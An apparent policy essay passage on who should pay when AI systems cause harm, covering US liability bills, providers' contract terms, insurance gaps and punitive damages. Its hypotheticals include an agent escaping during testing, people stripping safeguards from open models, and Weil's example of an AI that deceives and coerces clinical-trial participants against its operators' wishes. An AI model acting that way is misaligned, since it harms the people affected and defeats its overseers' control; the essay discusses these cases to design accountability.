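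Representative Lori Trahan's draft from the same month is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu says it is meant to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, and Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. That would help close a gap that Ramakrishnan and Weil both see in current law, where nobody may have to pay when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

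Strict liability for the developer alone would work well when an agent escapes during testing, but less well when a deployer is careless. If a shipping firm gave D's agent unrestricted access to its email and the agent sent fake invoices to 10,000 strangers, the firm could have prevented the harm in five minutes by changing a setting. Unless D could recover the damages from the firm, it would have to limit what its customers could do with the agent or charge all of them for the carelessness of a few.

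| Proposal | Covered harm | Liable party | Standard | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI LEAD Act | Physical, psychological, financial and reputational injury, and property damage | Developer; deployers that modify or misuse the system, or stand in for the developer | Reasonable care, warranty, and strict liability for defects | Introduced September 29, 2025 |
| Blackburn draft | Much the same | Developer; deployers that modify or misuse the system | Much the same, plus a chatbot duty of care | Discussion draft, March 18, 2026 |
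| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hacking by AI agents | Developer and operator | Developer: had reason to know of the danger and lacked reasonable safeguards. Operator: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | Announced October 1, 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Harm caused by AI agents | Developer | Liability despite reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 7, 2026 |

### Open models that other people modify

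Under the AI LEAD Act, the original developer of an open-weight model isn't strictly liable for harm caused solely by a substantial modification. But a change the developer could reasonably have anticipated isn't "substantial", and developers know that people strip safeguards out of open models. Similarly, under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, the developer remains the manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" alters the model. Both bills would therefore tend to hold the original developer responsible for the best-known kinds of tampering.

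When someone modifies an open model and causes harm, courts should ask what the developer could have done before release and at what cost, as well as whether it could have foreseen the change. Suppose a startup turns an open model into a companion for lonely teenagers. The developer could easily have foreseen this, but only the startup can check ages or step in when a conversation becomes dangerous, so the startup should pay. If a stranger instead strips out the model's safeguards and plans an attack, suing him is probably pointless. The developer's last chance to prevent the attack was before publication, when it could have tested the model without safeguards or left dangerous material out of the training data.

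Three scholars at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center propose a different approach based on medieval English animal law. According to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, they compare AI systems under someone's control to dogs, whose owners are responsible for them. Low-risk models that thousands of people have copied and modified are more like wild foxes, which people largely tolerated. Tolerating the harm may be acceptable for bad coding advice, though the victims get nothing. Wolves, which were dangerous and beyond anyone's control, had to be killed. But nobody can find and delete every copy of a published model, so for dangerous models the law has to concentrate on the decision to release them.

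### Chains of agents from several companies

Suppose a clinic asks company X's agent to move its patient records to new software. X's agent passes part of the job to company Y's agent, which wrongly marks some allergy records as duplicates. Company Z's agent deletes those records, and a patient dies of a drug reaction. Z's agent did what it was told, and no human chose this combination of agents.

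Anita Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, argues that existing doctrines fit such cases badly. A company that assembles a product from other firms' parts can be responsible for the result, but X never selected Y's or Z's agent in advance. Employers are responsible for what their employees do at work, but it isn't clear who authorized what Z's agent did. Joint and several liability looks more promising, but the patient's family would first have to prove that each company contributed to the death, and there is often no record of the agents' communications.

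Courts have occasionally relaxed that requirement. In a 1948 California case, two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from, so the state's Supreme Court made each hunter prove that it wasn't his. The patient's family could ask for similar treatment, but both hunters had been careless, whereas X and Z may have taken reasonable care.

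Srinivasan wants legislatures to require a log of every handoff and an identity that links each agent to its developer. She also wants explicit rules for dividing liability, and one option she offers is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless that developer proves otherwise. This fits the cheapest-avoider principle fairly well, because X could have limited its agent to partners that keep logs and pass basic tests.

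A large disaster would make the missing records a bigger problem. Jordi Weinstock, one of the Berkman Klein scholars, warns that an agent could spread one task across thousands of subagents, making it hard for any human to reconstruct what happened. Victims know whom to sue if one company runs all the subagents, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face breach. But if the subagents belong to 50 companies, logs may be the only realistic way to prove who contributed, and someone with an everyday injury would need the same kind of logs.

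### Does the size of the harm change who should pay?

One possible division is for developers and deployers to share liability for routine injuries and for developers alone to pay for catastrophes. The ARCH Act takes this approach to catastrophes by exempting deployers. In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) also separate the two problems, proposing one law on frontier models and catastrophic risks and another on algorithmic decision tools and consumer harms.

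But the size of the harm is only a rough guide to who could have prevented it. A companion chatbot's developer may be the only company involved in a routine injury, and a deployer could cause a catastrophe. Suppose a power company connects D's agent to its grid controls without installing a $2 million manual override, and an ordinary mistake by the agent causes a blackout that kills 150 people. D couldn't have installed the override, and if D alone had to pay, the power company would have less reason to install one.

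A single rule could divide liability for both everyday injuries and catastrophes if it held whoever controlled the danger liable. Developers would be liable for capabilities that came with the model, however many businesses used it, and deployers for what they added, such as their own training data or an agent's access to critical equipment. If both contributed, victims could collect the full damages from either one, which could then recover the other's share. Developers would pay for most of the catastrophes people fear, such as an engineered pandemic, because few deployers could do much to limit a model's capabilities in biology.

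The AI LEAD Act's stand-in provision would need an exception under this rule. A deployer should pay for routine injuries caused by an insolvent developer, since it chose that developer and can usually insure against such injuries. But it should not owe a trillion dollars for a danger that only the developer could have detected.

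## Contracts that shift the loss to customers and users

Tort law decides what a developer owes an injured person, but developers' contracts with their customers can move much of the cost to someone else. The law firm Dickinson Wright warned in November, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), that one of the biggest AI companies had updated its business terms to make customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes.

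The wording and timing match Meta's new Commercial Terms, which took effect on October 30, 2026. They cover any company that buys ads from Meta, runs a Facebook page or has a WhatsApp Business account. According to National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*, customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with" Meta's AI features and the content they produce. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that Meta took the same approach at Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that it bought.

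### What providers' terms contain

Most providers' terms cap what the provider will pay. Many also require the customer to indemnify the provider, that is, to cover its losses if someone else sues it. The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Meta's business terms.

| Terms | Limit on what the provider pays | When the customer must indemnify the provider |
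| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, consumer (January 1, 2026) | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is more | Only if the customer is a business |
| Anthropic, consumer (October 8, 2025) | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is more | For any claim related to the customer's use |
| Anthropic, business (in force in November 2026) | The last 12 months' fees, except under an indemnity | For claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that broke Anthropic's rules |
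| Meta, business (in force in November 2026) | Nothing for lost profits or for indirect or punitive damages | For claims arising from the use of Meta's business agents |

Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month could recover at most $240 under these terms, however badly ChatGPT injured them. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap for businesses to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is less. Google and Microsoft offer businesses similar terms. Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that the major providers don't guarantee accuracy and typically limit damages to a year's fees. Paying for a subscription doesn't seem to get individuals better terms, according to a survey of consumer products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by Loyal Agents, a project on AI agents' duties to their users.

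Providers also warn customers not to rely on their products. Microsoft's terms described its Copilot assistant as "for entertainment purposes only", though the company told reporters it would change the wording, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising agents and for whatever the agents do on their behalf.

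OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's business terms send most disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge and jury. Both rule out class actions. OpenAI's users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account. If 25 or more users with the same lawyers file similar claims at around the same time, the arbitration company hears them in batches of up to 50. A design flaw that injured 1,000 users could therefore lead to 20 separate proceedings, possibly with different outcomes.

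A release goes further than a liability ceiling, because the customer gives up the claim itself. On November 10, 2026, OpenAI published terms for its Business Hub, which shows companies how they appear in ChatGPT. Lawyers thought the terms might make publishers give up claims over material they had posted before signing up. OpenAI rewrote the terms within hours of a reporter's first inquiry, according to Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns*. The release now covers only claims arising from a company's own AI agent.

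Providers do accept some risks. If someone sues one of Anthropic's paying business customers, claiming that Claude's output or training data infringed a copyright, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment. OpenAI makes business customers a similar promise about outputs, but it doesn't cover customers who ignored its filters or should have known the output was infringing. Such promises became standard in 2023, though they generally don't cover people using free versions, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

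If developer D offered the same terms, it would promise to pay if its chatbot copied a photograph onto a clinic's website, but not if the chatbot told a patient to take a fatal dose. Yet the best reason for the copyright promise is that only the developer controls how it trains the model, and that applies to both cases. OpenAI's exceptions are also sensible, because they give customers a reason to use the filters.

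### A $20,000 contract and a $5 million injury

Suppose a small heating company pays $20,000 a year for an AI agent that handles its calls. The agent marks a report of a gas smell as a duplicate, so nobody checks it. The house explodes and leaves a neighbor with $5 million of injuries. A court would find the AI provider 70% responsible and the heating company 30%, and would let the neighbor collect the full amount from either one. The heating company has $480,000 in assets and no insurance that covers the accident.

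The heating company can't avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a customer after the airline's chatbot gave him the wrong rule on bereavement fares. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) notes that the airline was liable even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on its website.

If the neighbor sues only the heating company, the company owes her $5 million. It would like the provider to contribute its 70%, or $3.5 million, but their contract caps the provider's liability at $20,000. The neighbor therefore gets at most $500,000. The company might not get even the $20,000, because the provider could call the company's debt to the neighbor an "indirect" loss, which such contracts usually exclude. The company might also struggle to show that the provider broke any promise. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, which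 discusses British contracts, says that suppliers often promise to follow good industry practice but rarely promise that an agent's output will be accurate.

The neighbor should sue the provider too, because she never agreed to the $20,000 ceiling and can collect all $5 million from the provider. How much the provider can then recover from the heating company depends on their contract. The ceiling in Anthropic's business terms protects both sides, so under similar terms the company could argue that it owes the provider only $20,000. But if the contract includes an indemnity that covers the accident, the company owes the provider the full $5 million and pays what it can.

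| | Provider pays | Heating company pays | Neighbor goes without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbor sues only the heating company | $20,000 | $480,000 | $4.5 million |
| Neighbor also sues the provider, and the contract has no indemnity | $4.98 million | $20,000 | Nothing |
| Neighbor also sues the provider, and the heating company must indemnify it | $4.52 million | $480,000 | Nothing |

The indemnity bankrupts the heating company but saves the provider only $460,000. It would be worth much more against a national chain of heating companies, which could pay the whole $5 million for a provider that was mostly to blame. But a chain that size could probably negotiate better terms.

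Indemnities from customers who can pay also weaken deterrence. Suppose D's customers had to reimburse it for 70% of its $2 billion of routine injuries. Precaution R costs $400 million a year and halves those injuries, so it would save D $1 billion if D bore the whole loss. With the indemnities, R would save D only $300 million, which is less than R costs, so D wouldn't buy it.

Because a safer model would save customers the other $700 million, a few large customers with their own testing teams might be willing to pay D more for it. But a heating company can't easily tell whether one provider's agent is safer than another's. As National Law Review says of Meta's terms, the customer has the least insight into how the model behaves.

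### Strangers and injured users

A contract generally binds only the people who agree to it. Neither the families from the train station nor the plumber with the invented criminal record accepted D's terms, so D can't use a ceiling or an arbitration clause against them. An indemnity wouldn't help D much after a catastrophe either. If the tutoring company whose app the attacker used had promised to cover D's $4 billion in damages but owned only $5 million, D would recover about 0.125% of its loss. Contracts therefore do little to weaken the deterrent against catastrophes, unless the customer is very large.

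These contracts matter more for routine injuries, because the victim is often a user who clicked "I agree". At the September 2025 Senate hearing where Garcia and Adam Raine's father spoke, another mother testified that Character.AI had forced her into arbitration. She said the company relied on terms her son had accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100. Character.AI denied claiming that her case was worth only $100.

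OpenAI used its terms differently against the Raines. In its November 2025 answer to their suit, it argued that Adam had broken the rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, seeking information about self-harm and getting around its safeguards. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT's output at their "sole risk". OpenAI uses the alleged breaches to support its argument that Adam's misuse caused his death. But a company that lets 13-year-olds sign up can't easily claim that it couldn't foresee a 16-year-old doing so without asking his parents. A rule against an activity can also be evidence that the company expected it.

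Courts don't enforce every term. California law governs OpenAI's consumer terms and Anthropic's contracts with American businesses, and a California statute voids contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud, willful injury or violation of the law. In 1963 the state's Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission, stressing that people need hospitals and are in no position to bargain with them. In 2007 it held that a waiver signed by the mother of a disabled girl, who drowned at a city's summer camp, could not cover gross negligence. But California courts regularly enforce gyms' waivers of ordinary negligence, so a judge might have to decide whether a chatbot is an essential service, like a hospital, or an optional one, like a gym.

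Waivers are even weaker against product liability claims. American courts generally don't let the seller of a new product use standard terms to escape liability for physical injuries. That gives an injured user another reason to argue that a chatbot is a product.

Teenagers can usually cancel contracts they made as minors. Parents who sue over their own loss have a good argument that they never agreed to anything. However, a claim they inherit from the child may be subject to the child's contract. Under OpenAI's terms, a court, not the arbitrator, decides whether the arbitration clause is enforceable.

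European and British users have more protection. Contracts can't limit a manufacturer's liability under the EU directive, and British law bars businesses from excluding liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence.

### Voiding waivers or voiding indemnities

A bill that voids waivers mainly protects injured users and small deployers from the ceiling on damages. The AI LEAD Act, one such bill, would ban developers' terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. The heating company could then ask a court to strike out the $20,000 ceiling and make the provider pay its 70% share. It is less clear that the bill would void an indemnity, because an indemnity doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim and only lets the provider recover that money from someone else.

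The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use contracts to push liability onto startups that can't test or fix the underlying model. Its ARCH Act would void customers' promises to indemnify developers and bar forced arbitration and waivers, but only for catastrophic harm. The Act would therefore not help the heating company, and it would void indemnities mostly in cases where a small customer could pay only a fraction of the loss.

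Another problem with the ARCH Act's ban on forced arbitration is that the institute wrote it for state legislatures, and federal law protects arbitration agreements. In 2012 the US Supreme Court rejected a West Virginia rule against enforcing these agreements when families sued nursing homes over injuries and deaths. A state ban for AI would probably fail for the same reason. That would mainly affect people with routine injuries, since most victims of a catastrophe will never have agreed to arbitrate. Only Congress can reliably protect their right to sue, as it did in 2022 for people with claims of sexual harassment or assault.

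Both constituencies have good reasons to support limits on these contracts, because the contracts can keep injured users out of court and let developers pass on the cost of the risks they create. Groups from both already endorse the AI LEAD Act. Small businesses could also be useful allies, since they may face claims that far exceed their assets. Developers would presumably raise prices to cover the extra liability, but these businesses would pay it in small, predictable amounts.

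However, voiding every indemnity would also void some useful ones. Under the ARCH Act, D would have to pay the victims of the fatal blackout that the power company's missing manual override led to. A contract could give the power company a reason to install an override by making it reimburse D for damage that one would have prevented, but the Act would void that indemnity.

Many states have dealt with a similar problem in construction by voiding clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's carelessness. They still let the contractor seek reimbursement for the subcontractor's own mistakes. An AI bill could do the same at any scale of harm, voiding a deployer's promise to pay for dangers that came with the model but enforcing its promise to pay for dangers that the deployer added.

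## Making sure the defendant can pay

A court can order a company to pay $1 trillion, but it can't collect more than the company has. Economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) showed how this limit changes behavior before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a possible $30,000 judgment, since either would take everything he owns. He will therefore spend too little on safety, and he may take up a dangerous activity he would avoid if he expected to pay for all the harm.

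### Why D skips precaution P

Precaution P costs developer D $300 million a year and prevents an average of $505 million of harm a year. But D can lose at most $50 billion, even if the catastrophe costs $1 trillion. P lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which saves D an average of $25 million a year (1/2,000 of $50 billion). D can pay for near misses in full, so halving their chance saves it another $5 million a year. Under strict liability, P therefore saves D $30 million a year, a tenth of what it costs, so D doesn't take it.

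P would pay for itself only if D had about $590 billion to lose. D also has no financial reason to make the catastrophe smaller. Suppose a $10 million shutdown system would cut the damage from $1 trillion to $100 billion. The system would spare the public an average of $900 million a year, but it would save D nothing because D would go bankrupt either way.

Shavell finds that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a careful defendant owes nothing. If courts made a careless defendant pay for every catastrophe and near miss, without asking whether the precaution would have prevented it, taking the precaution would save the defendant $60 million a year. If the defendant owed damages only for accidents that the precaution would have prevented, taking it would again save $30 million. Neither figure is close to $300 million.

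D can, however, easily pay the $2 billion a year that its routine injuries cost, so precaution R saves it $1 billion. R costs $400 million, so D buys it.

A small deployer may not be able to pay for even one routine injury. The heating company whose AI agent missed a gas leak has $480,000 in assets. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 million explosion, and having an employee check its work would remove that risk for $2,000 a year. The check would prevent an average of $5,000 of harm a year but reduce the company's average liability payments by only $480, so the company would skip it for the same reason that D skips P. The judgment-proof problem depends on how large the harm is relative to the defendant's assets, so a bill that addresses it only for catastrophes would not solve it for the heating company.

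### Evidence from oil wells and factories

These calculations assume that companies respond to what they can lose. Studies of drilling and pollution suggest that many do.

Oil and gas wells can contaminate groundwater if nobody plugs them after they stop producing, and a small driller can go bankrupt and leave that job to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to post a bond, which works like insurance against environmental damage that the driller doesn't pay for. Each company had to comply when it renewed its annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers couldn't choose when to comply. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) used these staggered dates to measure the rule's effects.

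In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of drillers left the industry, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. The number of unplugged wells that departing companies abandoned fell from about 0.08 per lease to about 0.025. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* also reports that violations of water-protection rules fell by nearly a quarter. Blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69%, or by 51% when he used Louisiana as a comparison. He couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual companies, so the figures don't show which drillers became safer.

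The bond worked partly by driving out the worst companies. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), and many drillers with poor records left. Larger companies with better records took over most of their production.

A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving dangerous work into a smaller firm. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied work that causes disease many years later, when a small firm may have closed, and analyzed the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. In a book chapter of the same name, they link the stricter liability of the early 1970s to the arrival of small corporations in risky industries. This evidence is fairly indirect, because small firms might also enter a market for ordinary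 commercial reasons when liability changes.

*Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (NBER, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Companies tended to sell their least valuable wells to smaller companies. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not been sold. Small companies may also run old wells more cheaply, so avoiding liability is probably not the only reason for these sales.

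The clearest evidence on parent companies comes from a 1998 Supreme Court case, *United States v. Bestfoods*. Until then, courts in some regions made a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's toxic site if the parent had the power to control the subsidiary. The Supreme Court limited this to parents that had operated the site themselves. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared factories in those regions with factories in regions where the narrower rule already applied. In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose 5–9% at the affected factories relative to the others. The affected factories also made 15–17% fewer production changes to reduce pollution, although their output didn't measurably change. The effects were concentrated in the subsidiaries least able to pay, as Shavell's theory predicts.

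D could use the same method by moving its frontier models into a subsidiary with $1 billion. P would then save that subsidiary only $5.5 million a year, almost all of it from near misses. None of these studies tests how companies respond to a 1 in 1,000 chance of an enormous disaster, but they give lawmakers good reason to expect that some developers would try this method.

### What insurance is available in 2026?

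Insurance could increase what victims can collect, but AI developers have very little cover compared with the losses a catastrophe could cause. Carrier Management (2025) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). It had also discussed setting up a "captive", an insurance company it would own. A captive can reserve a developer's money for claims, but the money still comes from the developer.

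Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing to go public that the cost of a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Its insurance had not fully covered even its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

A few insurers sell policies for AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Two newer companies with links to the Lloyd's of London market, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, specialize in AI. Testudo's chief executive said that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale doesn't exist.

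Businesses that use AI have a different problem, because their ordinary policies may stop covering it. In January 2026 ISO, which writes the standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes three of them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
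- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a policy with this form could still pay for the gas explosion.
- CG 35 08 is for policies covering a company's products and completed work.

By the middle of the year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. That figure doesn't show how many customers have lost cover, since an insurer can file an exclusion without using it. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, though AIG had no plans to use its exclusion yet. WR Berkley's proposed wording covered "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could exclude claims in which AI played only a small part.

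Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), and a customer may discover what such a policy covers only after a dispute. Special AI policies can have gaps too. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which, read literally, could exclude almost any large language model. Mosaic, an insurer that covers some AI-enhanced software, has refused to cover the risks of models like ChatGPT for much the same reason, according to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*.

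### When one model fails everywhere

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to aicentral. He worries more about correlated loss, in which a fault in a widely used model leads to thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 heating companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million explosion in a given year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year, costing $50 million. It would very rarely have more than 20, so a reserve of $100 million would nearly always be enough.

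Now suppose all 10,000 companies use an agent built on D's model. The agent normally causes no explosions, but each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that a bad update causes 1,000 in one week. The average is still 10 explosions and $50 million a year, but the insurer now needs $5 billion to pay the claims from a bad week. Keeping that much money available is expensive, so the insurer will charge much more or refuse to cover the agent.

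Each of those explosions could be a routine injury to one family, but together they could bankrupt an insurer, so routine injuries are not always easier to insure than catastrophes. Insurance for deployers would be more dependable if the heating companies used agents built on several different models, or if D tested each update on a few customers first.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause have little reason to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the premium equaled the insurer's average annual payout, $1 trillion of catastrophe cover would cost D $1 billion a year. Of that, $950 million would go toward damages that D couldn't pay itself. A legislature could make D buy the cover anyway, as most states do with drivers.

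Compulsory insurance could work well for the heating company. A $5 million policy is well within the limits insurers already offer. If the insurer charged $5,000 a year and waived the charge for companies that check their agents' work, the heating company would spend $2,000 on the check. The neighbor could also collect from the insurer if the company caused an explosion. But the law would have to require a policy that covers AI, since a standard policy with the CG 40 47 exclusion wouldn't help her.

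Insurers would have much more trouble with D's catastrophe. The table shows what P would save D if D were strictly liable, including the $5 million from near misses. P still costs $300 million a year.

| Insurance for the catastrophe | What P saves D per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | $30 million |
| $10 billion on top of D's own $50 billion, with a lower premium if D adopts P | $35 million |
| $1 trillion, with a lower premium if D adopts P | $505 million |
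| $1 trillion, with the same premium whether or not D adopts P | $5 million |

Full cover at the right price would solve the deterrence problem, but no insurer sells it. A more realistic $10 billion policy would help victims a little and have almost no effect on D's choice. Full cover at a flat price would be worse for safety than no insurance, because D would no longer risk losing even its own $50 billion. Shavell (2005) reaches the same general conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finding that compulsory insurance improves safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and can reduce it if they can't.

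Insurers often test a model before covering it, which Hindustan Times describes as a de facto audit. As a skeptical outsider with its own money at risk, an insurer might ask harder questions than D's staff. Insurers could also require good security or monitoring as a condition of cover.

But an insurer pricing D's catastrophe risk would have no past catastrophes to learn from. The essayist Reddy points out that nuclear insurers could study fairly stable reactor designs, while frontier models change quickly and fail in poorly understood ways. If the insurer thought the annual chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, it would charge D only $100 million for full cover. P would then save D only $55 million in all, so D would skip it. An insurer might judge D by its near misses instead, but D could then earn a discount by buying precaution Q, which prevents only near misses.

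An insurer can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $20 billion sold D $1 trillion of cover. It could lose only its $20 billion, an expected loss of $20 million a year, so it could charge D $100 million a year and expect a profit. The premium would be a tenth of the expected harm, and the victims would receive very little. Regulators try to stop insurers from selling cover they can't pay out, but here that would mean forbidding the policy. The nuclear industry responded to this problem by combining an industry-wide pool with government support.

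Insurers can also leave the market suddenly. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which made polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. By 1983 at least a dozen American insurers were selling pollution cover, according to *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*. London reinsurers withdrew in 1984, and by the end of that year only about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, only two of which covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. If a law required AI developers to carry insurance and insurers withdrew in the same way, developers would have to stop work even if their models had not become more dangerous.

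Requiring frontier developers to buy more insurance than anyone sells would amount to banning their models. Some people would welcome that ban, but a legislature should vote on it openly rather than let it depend on how much risk insurers will accept. For now, compulsory insurance makes more sense for deployers and small developers, up to the limits insurers offer.

### Capital, parent companies and executives

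A legislature could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell points out that this avoids one danger of insurance, because a developer whose own money is at stake still has a reason to be careful. But D wouldn't buy P unless the requirement were about $590 billion, which would exclude nearly every developer, including careful ones. A requirement of $10 billion wouldn't persuade D to buy P, but it would stop D from moving its frontier models into a subsidiary with only $1 billion. The law would also have to prevent a developer from meeting the requirement and then paying the money out to shareholders.

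A smaller requirement could work for routine injuries. For instance, a companion chatbot company might have to keep $20 million available so that a few injured families could collect. But a startup with a safe product and only $5 million would have to wait, find an investor or buy insurance.

Making parent companies liable adds money to pay damages without keeping small independent firms out. It is most useful against a developer that puts its riskiest work in a subsidiary, and the *Bestfoods* evidence suggests that parents would respond to being liable. But if D had a parent that could pay another $450 billion, P would save the two companies $255 million a year, which is still less than it costs. Shavell adds that extending liability to another party reduces risk only if that party can control what the injurer does. A parent that appoints D's managers can tell them to adopt P, but a small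 shareholder can't.

Executives have far less money than their companies, but the threat of losing it may still influence them. Akey and Appel found that the rise in pollution came mainly from companies whose executives' pay gave them a reason to take risks. A law could therefore make executives wait several years for part of their pay and forfeit it after a serious accident. This might work better for near misses than for catastrophes, which would probably make the executives' shares worthless anyway. The law would also have to stop companies from reimbursing executives or buying them insurance against the loss.

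Prison can threaten even someone with no money left to lose. Shavell thinks it could deter people who would otherwise take excessive risks, but he notes that criminal penalties are costly to impose. Prosecutors would also have to identify what a particular executive did wrong, which could be difficult if hundreds of people worked on the model. Prison seems most appropriate for an executive who lied about test results or knowingly ignored a required safeguard.

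All of these measures are meant to make D expect a larger loss after a disaster. Courts could also award punitive damages after a near miss, while D can still pay. Or a regulator could order D to adopt P. This would work no matter how little money D had, but only if the regulator knew about P and could check that D was using it.

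## Punitive damages for harms too large to pay for

A larger award after a catastrophe wouldn't persuade developer D to buy precaution P, because D can't lose more than $50 billion. But a court could charge D for the risk earlier, after a near miss has exposed the danger and while D still has money. Punitive damages are the usual way to charge a defendant more than the harm it caused.

### Making up for the times nobody pays

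Suppose a factory secretly dumps waste, doing $100,000 of harm each time, and its neighbors catch it one time in four. If it pays $100,000 whenever it is caught, it pays an average of only $25,000 each time it dumps. *Deterrence and Damages* describes the standard economic remedy, which is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment. The factory would then owe $400,000 when caught, with $100,000 as compensation and $300,000 as punitive damages.

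Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Existing law puts more weight on how badly the defendant behaved and how rich it is. They also warn that when a corporation pays, its shareholders and customers may bear the cost instead of the employees who were to blame.

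Courts have occasionally reasoned similarly. In 2003 a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages against a motel that knowingly rented rooms with bedbugs. Each of the two guests who sued got $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, partly because the motel could otherwise have profited from the guests who never sued.

The multiplier doesn't work if a court applies it to the catastrophe itself. D would pay only 5% of the damages, so the formula gives a judgment of $20 trillion, but D would still pay only $50 billion.

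### Weil's proposal

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system does harm that its developer can pay for and the accident is related to a risk of harm too large to pay for. These damages would be for the larger risk.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The system was plainly not doing what its operators wanted, and it might have done something much worse. If the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the 100 participants, that gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages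 on top of the $100,000 for their own harm.

The extra damages would cover only risks that nobody could pay for, since ordinary compensation can deal with the rest. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil estimates that insurance policies top out at around $10 billion. He would start with a low threshold and let developers raise it by showing that they can insure more. The jury would have to judge the risk by what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the model. Claimants wouldn't have to prove malice or recklessness.

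The most important condition is that preventing the smaller accident should also help to prevent the catastrophe. Weil builds this into a formula for each claimant's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
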